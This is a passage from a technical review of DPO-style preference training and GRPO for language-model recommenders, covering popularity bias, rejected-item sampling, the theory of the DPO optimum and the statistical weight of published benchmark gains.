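DynamicPO improved HR@1 by only about half a percentage point on each dataset when applied to S-DPO with 15 rejected items. Such a small gain would be expected if S-DPO already gives little weight to easy items. DynamicPO adds less than 1% to training time, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for large sets because it has to score every rejected item before discarding most of them.

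### Full catalogues and several chosen items

Hu and colleagues tested only on lists of 21 candidates. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) compares the losses on full catalogues, using the same reference model for each. It also tests a new loss that handles several chosen items at once, such as all the films a user rated 5. The table shows NDCG@5 for a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The Reddit data are conversations in which people ask for recommendations.

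| Training | Goodreads | MovieLens-10M | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0870 | 0.0559 | 0.0915 |
| DMPO | 0.0932 | 0.0562 | 0.0981 |
| S-DPO | 0.1181 | 0.0631 | 0.1043 |
| DPO losses summed over all combinations | 0.1252 | 0.0672 | 0.1147 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.1288 | 0.0751 | 0.1369 |

DMPO's lead over DPO is small relative to the standard errors of 0.002 to 0.0035, while S-DPO's lead over DMPO on Goodreads is clear. The losses ranked in the same order with a model one-sixth the size. Zhu and colleagues criticize DMPO's average because it doesn't correspond to the probability of any ranking.

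The method in the row above Mult-DPO pairs every chosen item with every rejected one. On Goodreads, it achieves about two thirds of Mult-DPO's improvement over S-DPO, so much of that improvement seems to come from using several chosen items.

Plackett–Luce also gives an exact probability that all chosen items rank above all rejected ones, but the formula sums over every order of the chosen items. Ten chosen items have 3.6 million orders, and a shorter form of the sum still has 1,024 terms. Mult-DPO replaces it with a simpler loss for n chosen items:

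L_Mult-DPO = −Σ r(chosen item) + n · ln Σ exp(r(any candidate))

Apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, this loss is never lower than the exact one. With one chosen item, it is S-DPO. However, it pushes the chosen items towards equal rewards. Suppose two chosen items have 60% and 30% of the softmax total. The upward push on a chosen item's reward is 1 minus its share times the number of chosen items, so the first item gets 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, and training lowers its reward even though the user liked it.

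For Mult-DPO on Goodreads, Zhu and colleagues chose a β of 0.005, while Chen and colleagues used 1 in their experiments. A β this low would weaken the focus on hard items in any softmax loss. In the example with ten rejected items and the same changes in probability, the hard item would receive 10.3% of the downward push, about the same as each easy item. The log-ratios would have to differ by hundreds for the weights to differ clearly.

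### Borrowing rejected items from similar users

More rejected items also require more computation and memory. Zhu and colleagues reduce the computation by processing each user's history once and reusing the result for every title. With a 300-token history and five-token titles, scoring 16 titles instead of two then adds only about 23% to the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Memory is a tighter limit, and in Ding and colleagues' tests of S-DPO, their GPUs could fit at most 15 rejected items per history.

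Their method, NAPO, increases the number without scoring more titles. Suppose the model has already computed how likely user V is to choose a rejected film. NAPO reuses that number in the loss of user U if SASRec judges their histories to be similar. The loss is

L_NAPO = −ln σ( β ln π(y_w | x) − ln Σ π(y_i | x_i)^β − γ )

Here x_i is the history for which the model scored item i, and γ is the required lead of the chosen item over the rejected ones. The method uses no reference model. In a batch of 16 histories, each user's chosen item is compared with that user's own sampled items and those of the ten most similar other users. Sampling three items per user therefore gives 33 rejected items for each comparison, and sampling 19 gives 209. The similarity filter is loose, since it excludes only five of the 15 other users.

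The borrowed number is an approximation because it measures V's interest in the film, not U's. Using it also changes what the model learns. If gradients pass through the borrowed number, U's loss makes the film less likely for V's history, and that change affects U's recommendations only through shared weights.

Even so, adding sharing to S-DPO greatly increased HR@1, from 0.6661 to 0.7408 on Goodreads and from 0.6448 to 0.6857 on LastFM. The number of items can't fully explain this, because NAPO with one sampled item per user, equivalent to 11, outperformed S-DPO with 15 items scored for the right user. Sampling three items instead of one brought no further gain.

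With the same number of sampled items, NAPO trained 20 to 24% faster than S-DPO. Ding and colleagues attribute much of this to sharing, but sharing doesn't reduce the number of titles the policy has to score. The speedup more likely comes from dropping the reference model.

NAPO's adaptive lead, which depends on how confident SASRec is that the rejected items are true negatives, follows the formula

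γ = γ₀ · ( 1 + α · (average confidence in the batch − recent average) )

Ding and colleagues set γ₀ to 1 and α to 0.3. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, these settings change the required lead very little. For example, a batch average of 0.60 against a recent average of 0.55 raises it from 1 to 1.015. When the rest of the margin is zero, this changes the gradient weight from 0.731 to 0.734. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to produce the reported gain of two percentage points on Goodreads, and repeated runs with different random seeds would help establish whether it does.

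## Concentration on popular items

S-DPO and most related methods draw rejected items at random, so a popular item appears far more often as the chosen item than as the rejected one. Gao and colleagues argue that DPO then favours popular items more strongly than users do, and designed SPRec to prevent this.

### Popular items after SFT

Language models start out with only a moderate preference for popular items. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) found that their popularity bias on MovieLens was usually smaller than that of conventional recommenders. Telling the model in the prompt to avoid mainstream blockbusters was enough to make the bias negative.

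Fine-tuning on click logs adds to the bias. According to *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System* (2024), fine-tuned models over-recommend item groups that are common in the training data, especially as the top recommendation. The models also recommended some genres that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so pretraining contributes too.

*Echoes in Filter Bubble* (Yin, Zhu et al., 2026) measured concentration on popular items in three recommenders that use semantic IDs and have no DPO stage. The most popular fifth of items filled more than 97% of the recommendation lists. In LC-Rec, HR@10 was about 45 times as high for these items as for the rest. Replacing LC-Rec's 0.6-billion-parameter language model with larger ones, up to 8 billion parameters, didn't reduce the bias.

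Some of this concentration comes from ranking itself. Suppose 60% of the users with a given history choose film A and 40% choose film B. A model that predicts these shares exactly still ranks A first for all of these users. Top-ranked recommendations can therefore be much more concentrated than users' choices, even when the model's probabilities are correct.

Other researchers trace the bias to the SFT loss. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised LLM Recommenders via Flow-guided Tuning*, attribute it to likelihood maximization and replace SFT with a method that trains the model to recommend items in proportion to their share of the data. Yin and colleagues point out that the tokens of rare items are seldom the right answer, so nearly every training step lowers their probability.

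Neither argument shows that the loss itself favours popular items. The average push on a token's logit over the data is p − π, where p is how often the token is correct and π is the probability the model gives it. This is zero when p = π, for both rare and common tokens. The bias must therefore come from imperfect learning, for instance because a model with shared weights has too few examples of a rare item to learn which users want it.

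Small errors of this kind can compound over the tokens of an item's code. If the model overstates the probability of a popular item's token by a factor of 1.5 at each of four steps, it overstates the probability of the whole item by a factor of about five. To limit this, Yin and colleagues assign codes to the popular items first. Each rare item then gets the code of the most similar popular item plus further tokens, so the model chooses between the two at only one step. A second loss penalizes similar popular items when the right answer is a rare one. These changes substantially reduced the bias but slightly lowered overall accuracy.

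### From the odds in a pair to the best policy

To see what DPO adds, take all users with the same history x. Let p(y) be the share of them who chose item y, and q(y) the probability that the engineers' sampling rule draws y as the rejected item. A pair made up of items A and B can arise in two ways. A is the chosen item and B the rejected one with probability p(A) · q(B), and the reverse happens with probability p(B) · q(A). The odds that A is the chosen item are therefore

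p(A) · q(B) / ( p(B) · q(A) ) = [ p(A)/q(A) ] / [ p(B)/q(B) ]

The average DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) equals the share of these pairs in which A is the chosen item, which means that e^m equals the odds. By the definition of the margin,

e^m = ( [ π(A)/π_ref(A) ] / [ π(B)/π_ref(B) ] )^β

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) uses the same relation between the odds in a pair and the two models' probabilities. Setting the two expressions equal and taking the power 1/β gives

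π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × ( [ p(A)/q(A) ] / [ p(B)/q(B) ] )^(1/β)

A single distribution satisfies this equation for every pair of items at once:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × ( p(y)/q(y) )^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the values still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Gao and colleagues base their argument on this theorem. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove the same result for language models in general.

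The theorem assumes only that the chosen and rejected items are drawn independently, because the odds then reduce to one number per item, p(y)/q(y). People's preferences don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, the draws aren't fully independent, because engineers never use the item that the user chose as the rejected item. With uniform sampling this makes no difference, since every other item is still equally likely to be drawn.

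Comparing the formula with the RLHF optimum shows that DPO's implicit reward is ln(p(y)/q(y)), so an item gets a high reward if it is chosen more often than it is rejected. When the rejected items are random, q is the same for all items, so the reward depends only on how often users with this history chose the item.

### Counting the data twice

The reference model has already learned from the same choices. If SFT worked perfectly, π_ref equals p, and with a uniform q the optimum becomes

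π*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

The same data therefore influence the model twice, once through the reference model and again through the preference pairs. Suppose three films have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among users with the same history.

| Distribution | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' choices and SFT model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| DPO optimum, β = 5 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| DPO optimum, β = 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
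| DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

As β approaches zero, only the most common choice remains. Gao and colleagues link the effect to values of β below 1, but under these assumptions every value of β sharpens the distribution. If the reference were uniform instead, the optimum at β = 1 would be p itself.

They also attribute the effect to the KL penalty behind DPO. This penalty is a reverse divergence, which favours concentrating probability on the target's peaks, whereas the forward divergence in SFT favours covering the whole target distribution. The difference matters when a model can't represent its target exactly. The model in the three-film example can, so the sharpening there comes entirely from the exponent.

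### One user's list keeps its order

The theorem is weaker evidence of popularity bias than it may seem, because p(y) is an item's share among users with a particular history, not its overall popularity. Among fans of silent films, the film with the largest share may be one that hardly anyone else watches, and sharpening would make that film more dominant for them.

Sharpening also keeps the order of the items. If p(A) is greater than p(B), then p(A)² is greater than p(B)², and the same is true for any positive power. Sharpening would therefore make suggestions less varied if the recommender draws them at random from the model's probabilities, but it would not change the list if the recommender shows each user the K most probable items.

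Beam search is a partial exception, because it ranks the openings of titles before whole titles. In the earlier example, a search that kept one candidate discarded a stand-alone film with a probability of 0.20 in favour of ten films that shared a first word and had a probability of 0.03 each. Sharpening by squaring the probabilities gives the ten films a total of 0.009 and the stand-alone film 0.04 before rescaling, so the search now finds the stand-alone film and its output is closer to the true ranking.

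### When popularity overrides taste

DPO moves a blockbuster above a film that suits the user better only when its correction depends too little on the user's history. In the extreme case, the model learns only each item's share s(y) of all choices in the data, and its probabilities become proportional to π_ref(y | x) × s(y)^(1/β).

Suppose the SFT model gives a silent film a probability of 0.30 for one of its fans and a blockbuster 0.10. Overall, the silent film accounts for 1% of choices and the blockbuster for 5%. With β = 1, multiplying each film's probability by its overall share gives 0.003 for the silent film and 0.005 for the blockbuster, so the blockbuster moves ahead. With β = 5, the correction raises the blockbuster relative to the silent film by a factor of only 1.4, so the silent film stays ahead.

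Sampling rejected items at random encourages such a shortcut. In the earlier Goodreads example, each book is sampled as the rejected item about three times. A bestseller chosen by 100 readers is therefore preferred in 100 comparisons and rejected in about three, so the model can lower its loss by raising that book's probability for every reader, whatever their history.

SFT has already taught the model that the book is popular, but DPO still starts by giving these easy comparisons the same weight as every other pair.

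Whether a model takes the shortcut depends on how easily it can learn popularity compared with individual taste. Research on conventional recommenders suggests that popularity is easy to learn. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) studies models that represent each user and item by a short vector. If we write such a model's scores as a table of users and items, the strongest single pattern in the table closely resembles the list of item popularities. The paper proves a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the two:

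cos ≥ √( (2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α) )

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and the i-th most popular item has a number of interactions proportional to i^(−α). For α = 3, the similarity is at least 0.89. The proof requires α > 2, so the second most popular item must have less than a quarter as many interactions as the first. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (Lyubinin, 2025) extends the result to arbitrary popularity distributions and gives the conditions under which the alignment holds. Neither paper covers language models or DPO, but a model with limited capacity would plausibly learn such a strong pattern first.

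Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, describe popularity as one of several confounders, which are outside circumstances that influence the data without reflecting stable tastes. During COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, people bought more medical supplies and fitness equipment, and a model could wrongly conclude that interest in one implies interest in the other. They show that DPO tends to rely on a confounder if it is more common among chosen items than among rejected ones. When the rejected items are picked at random, popularity always meets this condition.

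In the experiments that introduced CausalDPO, models trained with standard DPO recommended items from the most popular of five groups more often after training and items from the least popular groups less often. CausalDPO is meant to correct this. It clusters the training examples by the model's internal vectors and penalizes differences between the model's outputs across the clusters. It improved four evaluation measures by an average of 17% when the test data differed systematically from the training data. According to the theory behind CausalDPO, relying on popularity does harm only when the relation between users' histories and item popularity changes after training. If the same items stay popular, relying on popularity can improve accuracy.

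### A test without user histories

Gao and colleagues checked their theorem in a cold-start experiment, where the model has no history for the user. They used 100 items divided into five groups by popularity. SFT left a slight popularity bias, and DPO increased it.

This setting suits the theorem well because, without histories, the model can't tell users apart, so p(y) is an item's overall popularity. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether popularity overrides personal taste. It does confirm that DPO sharpens a distribution that all users share.

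### Mixed results with real histories

The main experiments use histories from four datasets to compare BIGRec, which has no preference stage, with DMPO, S-DPO and SPRec. For about 1,000 test users per dataset, Gao and colleagues recorded each system's first recommendation and calculated the share that went to the three items it recommended most often. The table shows these shares from the paper's first version, dated December 2024.

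| Training | MovieLens | Goodreads | Amazon CDs | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only (BIGRec) | 25.6% | 31.7% | 26.0% | 39.1% |
| DMPO | 26.2% | 34.3% | 21.6% | 30.1% |
| S-DPO | 27.8% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 32.7% |
| SPRec | 15.1% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 25.6% |

On Goodreads, both DPO methods concentrated recommendations more than SFT did, but on CDs and Steam they concentrated them less. In the final version, the Goodreads shares are 33.1% for DMPO and 32.7% for S-DPO, compared with 31.7% for BIGRec, and the increase on MovieLens has disappeared. With 1,000 test cases, the Goodreads differences of one or two percentage points could easily be chance.

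Results for longer lists are also inconsistent across datasets. In the first version, the three most frequent items filled 18.1% of the top-five places on Steam with BIGRec, 8.9% with DMPO and 7.6% with S-DPO. On Goodreads, the equivalent share rose from 11.7% with BIGRec to more than 13% with both DPO methods.

Gao and colleagues interpret the results on CDs and Steam as a shift towards moderately popular items. On both datasets, the top three items made up a smaller share of recommendations, but the number of different items recommended hardly changed. On Steam, BIGRec's first recommendations included 194 different games per 1,000 users, and DMPO's included 215.

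These results are consistent with the theorem, which leaves the order of each user's items unchanged and so doesn't predict any change in first recommendations. But they contradict the broader claim that DPO with random rejected items always concentrates recommendations on a few favourites. The measure also counts the items that the system recommends most often, which may not be the most popular ones in the log. The paper notes that a model can favour a title just because it contains common words such as "the".

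### Changing which items are rejected

The theorem also suggests a remedy, because engineers control q. If they draw rejected items in proportion to overall popularity s(y), the ratio becomes p(y)/s(y), which measures how much more often users with this history choose the item than users in general do. In RosePO, Liao and colleagues included popular items among the rejected ones to offset the popularity bias of fine-tuning.

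Sampling rejected items in proportion to their popularity can overcorrect for the concentration on popular items. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of choosing a blockbuster that accounts for 5% of all choices, and a 5% chance of choosing a niche film that accounts for 0.1%. With a perfect SFT model as the reference and β = 1, the optimal policy gives each item y a probability proportional to p(y)²/s(y), where p(y) is the user's chance of choosing the item and s(y) is its share of all choices. This ratio is 0.8 for the blockbuster and 2.5 for the niche film, so the niche film ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to choose the blockbuster.

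*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reads the theorem in reverse. If the chosen items follow the reference model's distribution, each target policy π* corresponds to exactly one distribution of rejected items:

q(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × ( π_ref(y)/π*(y) )^β

DPO would leave the SFT model unchanged only if engineers drew the rejected items from that model. To flatten its distribution, they would have to reject its most probable items even more often than it recommends them.

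### SPRec: rejecting the model's own recommendations

SPRec takes its rejected items from the model in training. After an initial SFT run, each iteration has three steps:

1. The current model makes a recommendation for each history in the training data. This becomes the rejected item, and the user's actual choice is the chosen one.
2. An SFT step trains the model on the chosen items.
3. A DPO step trains it on the pairs.

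The example in Gao and colleagues' published code runs five such iterations on 5,000 training examples. They recommend limiting the data this way so that SPRec trains on no more examples than the methods it is compared with.

The idea behind SPRec comes from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), which trains a chat model to distinguish human answers from those of its own previous version. In SPRec, an item the model recommends too often is also rejected more often. The Goodreads dataset in these tests has 4,058 books, so a book the model recommends with probability 0.20 is rejected about 800 times as often as under uniform random sampling.

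If the model at iteration t, written π_t, supplies both the reference and the rejected items, the theorem gives

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) × ( p(y)/π_t(y) )^(1/β)

When β = 1, π_t cancels and the optimum is p, however biased the earlier model was. For example, a model that ordinary DPO has sharpened to probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 would return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pan and colleagues also note the special case of β = 1.

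With β = 5, the model moves only part of the way to p in one iteration. With β = 0.1, it overshoots, and the least common of the three films ends up with a probability of 0.96. However, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning* proves that once the model matches p, no change can lower the loss at any β.

### Why self-play needs SFT

These formulas require rejected items sampled in proportion to the model's probabilities. In that case, the DPO step would do little that SFT doesn't already do. At the start of DPO every pair has a weight of 0.5, and the average downward push is proportional to

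Σ π(y) · ∇ ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. Only the upward push on the chosen items remains, which equals the SFT update multiplied by β/2. Pan and colleagues prove that when the rejected answers always come from the current model and β is small, DPO closely resembles SFT with an added KL penalty. In their chat experiments, continued SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO with newly sampled rejected answers scored 37.6. On a second dataset, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0.

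In SPRec, by contrast, the DPO step changed the recommendations a great deal. The most likely reason is that SPRec uses the model's predicted recommendation as the rejected item, rather than a random draw from the model's probabilities. When SPRec uses several rejected items per history, it explicitly takes the most probable ones from a beam search.

Suppose the model has learned the shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 correctly and always recommends film A. For the half of users who chose A, the chosen and rejected items are identical, so the pair has no effect. For the other half, A is always the rejected item, so with enough training DPO alone would push its probability towards zero, even though it is the most common choice. The SFT step counteracts this by raising A's probability whenever a user chose it.

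The ablation results fit this account. The table shows the share of first recommendations that went to the top three items, followed by HR@5.

| Version | MovieLens | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPRec | 15.1% / 0.0388 | 21.7% / 0.0330 | 25.6% / 0.0910 |
| Without SFT steps | 8.4% / 0.0184 | 23.9% / 0.0270 | 22.6% / 0.0880 |
| Without DPO steps | 27.1% / 0.0316 | 29.7% / 0.0350 | 39.1% / 0.0790 |
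| Random rejected items | 22.2% / 0.0286 | 33.8% / 0.0420 | 25.3% / 0.0860 |

SPRec's recommendations on MovieLens were even less concentrated without the SFT steps, but they included fewer than half as many of the right films. Without the DPO steps, the recommendations stayed about as concentrated as BIGRec's on MovieLens and Steam, so extra SFT doesn't explain SPRec's diversity.

The last two rows also isolate the effect of random rejected items better than the comparison with DMPO and S-DPO does, because the rest of the procedure stays the same. Adding DPO with random items raised the top three's share by four percentage points on Goodreads and by less than two on CDs, but lowered it by five on MovieLens and by 14 on Steam. On Steam, random items reduced concentration as much as the model's own recommendations did.

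### Diversity and accuracy

The next table compares SPRec with the baselines in the first version of the paper. Diversity is the number of different items among the first recommendations, divided by the number of test users.

| Dataset | Diversity, BIGRec | Diversity, SPRec | HR@5, BIGRec | HR@5, DMPO | HR@5, S-DPO | HR@5, SPRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.194 | 0.281 | 0.0347 | 0.0316 | 0.0347 | 0.0388 |
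| Goodreads | 0.142 | 0.209 | 0.0310 | 0.0390 | 0.0440 | 0.0330 |
| Amazon CDs | 0.320 | 0.386 | 0.0132 | 0.0102 | 0.0092 | 0.0143 |
| Steam | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.0780 | 0.0850 | 0.0810 | 0.0910 |

SPRec recommended 21 to 51% more distinct items than BIGRec and was slightly more accurate on every dataset. But on Goodreads it was less accurate than both DPO methods, with 33 correct books per 1,000 users compared with 39 for DMPO and 44 for S-DPO. When SPRec used random items as the rejected ones, the figure rose to 42, so rejecting the model's own recommendations probably caused the lower accuracy. Many readers may have chosen the books that the model recommended most often.

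The accuracy differences are small in absolute terms. On CDs, SPRec beats BIGRec by a single test case. The gains in diversity are much larger and appear on all four datasets. In a further test with 1,024 training examples, replacing a growing share of SPRec's rejected items with random ones steadily reduced diversity and accuracy. Using several of the model's top recommendations as rejected items increased diversity further and left accuracy stable.

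More varied recommendations don't necessarily match each user's tastes better. Gao and colleagues partly address this by comparing the categories of recommended items with those in users' histories. On every dataset, the categories of SPRec's first recommendations matched the histories better than BIGRec's did. But a system can recommend the right genres and still give blockbusters to people who prefer obscure films, or the reverse.

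*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) compares the popularity of recommended items with that of the items in each user's history. In one of its analyses, the recommendations were mostly too obscure for users' tastes, and methods that lowered popularity for everyone made the mismatch worse. Adjusting the correction to each user's estimated bias improved the match and kept the recommendations' overall popularity roughly the same.

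## Measured gains over fine-tuning and the reinforcement-learning alternative

How much DPO adds to SFT depends mainly on the test. On short candidate lists it often adds several percentage points, while on full catalogues the published gains range from zero to 25%. Since 2025, several groups have replaced DPO with reinforcement learning and reported larger improvements, though much of their advantage seems to come from choosing better rejected items.

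### Gains on short lists

On Goodreads, S-DPO picked the right book from 21 candidates in 66% of cases, compared with 50% for the fine-tuned baseline TALLRec. Chen and colleagues also trained a version with a single rejected item, which is ordinary DPO, and it reached 64%. Using several rejected items therefore accounts for two or three of the 16 percentage points. The rest is the combined effect of DPO and a different SFT stage, which computes the loss only on item titles.

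Tests with three other language models separate these two effects. The table shows HR@1, with eight rejected items for S-DPO.

| Model and dataset | SFT only | DPO | S-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, LastFM | 0.5980 | 0.6084 | 0.6365 |
| Mistral 7B, LastFM | 0.7828 | 0.7415 | 0.7820 |
| Pythia 2.8B, LastFM | 0.1611 | 0.1896 | 0.2200 |
| Llama 1 7B, MovieLens | 0.3895 | 0.3789 | 0.4526 |
| Mistral 7B, MovieLens | 0.4211 | 0.4421 | 0.4947 |
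| Pythia 2.8B, MovieLens | 0.1053 | 0.1271 | 0.1474 |

TALLRec scored 0.418 on LastFM with Llama 2. The SFT stage before S-DPO reached 0.598 with the older Llama 1, and the preference stage then added less than four points. Most of S-DPO's lead over TALLRec on this dataset therefore seems to come from better SFT. The choice of language model also mattered more than the preference stage, since Mistral with SFT alone beat Llama 2 with S-DPO by 12 points.

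DPO improved on SFT in four of the six cases, and S-DPO did so in five. With Mistral on LastFM, DPO scored four points lower than SFT and S-DPO only matched it, although the paper describes S-DPO as consistently better than SFT.

Some of the gains also have little to do with predicting what users like. On MovieLens, S-DPO raised the share of Pythia's answers that named a film from the candidate list from 57% to 87%. The share of these valid answers that were correct fell slightly, from 18.5% to 16.9%. The preference stage had taught this model to follow the answer format, which more SFT or constrained decoding could also have achieved.

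Ouyang and colleagues found that DPO outperformed SFT on all five datasets they tested. Liao and colleagues, who used the SFT model's own errors as the rejected items, found that DPO did worse than SFT on all three of their datasets.

### How many test cases?

The MovieLens scores come from a very small test: Chen and colleagues used a tenth of the dataset's 943 sequences, and the reported figures are consistent with a test set of 95. DPO's score of 0.4947 is 47 out of 95, rounded, and S-DPO's 0.5263 is 50 out of 95. The valid ratios of 0.9684 and 0.9895 match 92 and 94 out of 95.

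The standard error of a share p measured on n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p near 0.5 and n = 95, it is 0.051, so a 95% confidence interval extends about ten percentage points in each direction.

S-DPO and DPO answered the same 95 questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than one between two separate samples. But if S-DPO correctly answered the 47 questions that DPO did and three more, the models differed on only three questions. If each of those was equally likely to favour either model, all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time. S-DPO's lead over LLaRA, the strongest baseline, is five questions, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 6%.

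The Goodreads results support firmer conclusions. A tenth of the dataset's 6,031 sequences is about 603 cases, which gives a standard error of 0.019. The 16-point lead over TALLRec is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference of about two points between DPO and S-DPO could be due to chance.

Another problem is that S-DPO's reported 47% improvement over LLaRA on LastFM is not a like-for-like comparison, because Chen and colleagues must have tested S-DPO on a different or larger set of questions. TALLRec's score of 0.4180 and LLaRA's of 0.4508 match 51 and 55 out of 122, which is a tenth of the dataset's 1,220 sequences. S-DPO's valid ratio of 0.9992 is impossible with fewer than about 1,180 answers.

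The tests of other language models on LastFM are more consistent with each other. Their valid ratios near 1 differ in steps of 0.0004, which suggests about 2,500 answers and a standard error of 0.01. If so, Mistral's four-point drop under DPO is unlikely to be noise, unless many of the answers concern the same few histories.

### Full catalogues

Li and colleagues tested three preference methods as baselines for ILRec, their token-level alternative to DPO. They removed the candidate list from the prompts and ranked every item in the catalogue. The table shows HR@10 for each method applied after SFT, using BIGRec, which represents items by title, and LC-Rec, which uses semantic IDs.

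| Training | BIGRec, instruments | BIGRec, arts | BIGRec, games | LC-Rec, instruments | LC-Rec, arts | LC-Rec, games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.1004 | 0.0979 | 0.0677 | 0.1062 | 0.1045 | 0.0984 |
| RosePO | 0.0983 | 0.0927 | 0.0655 | 0.1006 | 0.1053 | 0.0927 |
| S-DPO | 0.1016 | 0.0981 | 0.0665 | 0.1069 | 0.1049 | 0.0975 |
| SPRec | 0.1021 | 0.0991 | 0.0683 | 0.1041 | 0.1065 | 0.0996 |

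S-DPO raised or lowered the result by at most 0.0012. On instruments with BIGRec, a 0.0012 gain is 30 more hits among 24,773 users, and each score has a standard error of 0.0019. SPRec helped slightly in five of the six cases. RosePO did worse than SFT in five, and on arts with BIGRec its score was nearly four standard errors lower.

These tests have over 250 times as many cases as the MovieLens test, so a real gain of several points would be obvious. However, Li and colleagues ran the preference methods as competitors to their own method, ILRec, and may have tuned them less carefully. They gave RosePO one rejected item per history and S-DPO five random ones.

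Li and colleagues also found DPO-type methods more stable on short lists, which they attribute to the model having fewer items to reject. Another reason is that Chen and colleagues trained and tested S-DPO on similar tasks. It learns to prefer the chosen item to random items from the list, and is then tested on picking the right item out of 20 random ones. In a full catalogue, the right item competes mainly with the few items at the top of the ranking, which a random sample rarely includes.

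### A decoding change that matches S-DPO

A second set of full-catalogue tests appears to contradict this. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on Amazon toys, Amazon industrial products and Yelp reviews of local businesses. The table shows HR@10 for the methods they compared, including two versions of ReRe, their own reinforcement-learning method.

| Method | Toys | Industrial | Yelp |
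|---|---|---|---|
| BIGRec (SFT) | 0.0715 | 0.1370 | 0.0398 |
| D³ (SFT with different decoding) | 0.0940 | 0.1500 | 0.0492 |
| S-DPO | 0.0897 | 0.1524 | 0.0467 |
| SPRec | 0.0920 | 0.1525 | 0.0489 |
| ReRe without SFT | 0.1125 | 0.1707 | 0.0408 |
| ReRe after SFT | 0.0992 | 0.1546 | 0.0499 |

In this comparison, S-DPO beat BIGRec by 11 to 25%. But D³, which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2024, did about as well as S-DPO without preference training. D³ beat S-DPO on the toys and Yelp datasets, and both had an NDCG@10 of 0.1082 on industrial products.

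D³ changes how a fine-tuned model produces its list. It adds scores from a conventional recommender and drops length normalization, a common step in beam search that divides a title's log-probability by its number of tokens.

Length normalization can distort a ranking of titles by favoring those whose later tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one title has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, for a total probability of 0.10. Another has five tokens, the first with a probability of 0.05 and the rest with a probability of 1, for a total of 0.05. The second title is half as probable, but the search ranks it higher because its average log-probability per token is −0.60, against −1.15 for the first.

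Tan and colleagues also dropped length normalization for S-DPO, SPRec and ReRe, but do not list BIGRec as having received this change. If BIGRec kept it, the gap between BIGRec and S-DPO reflects both DPO and a decoding change that requires no training. The missing comparison is between S-DPO and BIGRec's SFT model with exactly the same decoding.

S-DPO's β may also have been unsuitable. Tan and colleagues set it to 0.1, which did poorly in Chen and colleagues' tests. The best β may differ between the two studies because their prompts and language models differ, but Tan and colleagues don't report searching for it.

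### Reinforcement learning on the model's own lists

In ReRe, Tan and colleagues replace the fixed rejected items of DPO-type training with items the current model generates, and the implicit reward with one based on the log. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a simple rule can check each answer.

Their algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which other researchers developed in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. PPO trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids this by generating a group of G answers to the same prompt and comparing each reward r with the others in the group:

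A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Here A is the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits the size of each update and includes a KL penalty. Tan and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and updated the reference model during training.

ReRe generates 16 items per history by constrained beam search, so all of them exist and no two are the same. In its simplest form, the item the user actually chose gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If the right item is among the 16, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. Leaving aside title length, the limit on updates and the KL penalty, training then moves the model in the direction

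√15 · [ ∇ ln π(right item) − (1/15) Σ ∇ ln π(other item) ]

The part in brackets is the same as in DMPO, the loss that averages over rejected items. GRPO differs in two ways. First, its 15 rejected items are the strongest competitors in the current model's list, which avoids the many easy items that weaken DMPO. Second, its weight doesn't shrink as the margin over the reference model grows, so it keeps correcting a badly misordered pair at full strength.

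If the right item is missing from the group, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the example. This probably happens often early in training, since even the best finished model placed the right industrial product in its top ten in only 17% of test cases.

### Penalizing high-ranked mistakes

The simple reward treats all wrong items alike. Tan and colleagues therefore add a ranking reward, which penalizes a wrong item more if the model ranked it higher. For a wrong item at rank ρ it is

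R_rank = −[ 1/log(ρ + 1) ] / Σ [ 1/log(ρ_j + 1) ]

The sum runs over the wrong items in the group, so their penalties add up to −1. The table shows a group of four in which the right item is third.

| Rank | Item | Advantage, simple reward | Reward with ranking term | Advantage with ranking term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | −0.58 | −0.49 | −0.83 |
| 2 | Wrong | −0.58 | −0.31 | −0.52 |
| 3 | Right | 1.73 | 1 | 1.71 |
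| 4 | Wrong | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.36 |

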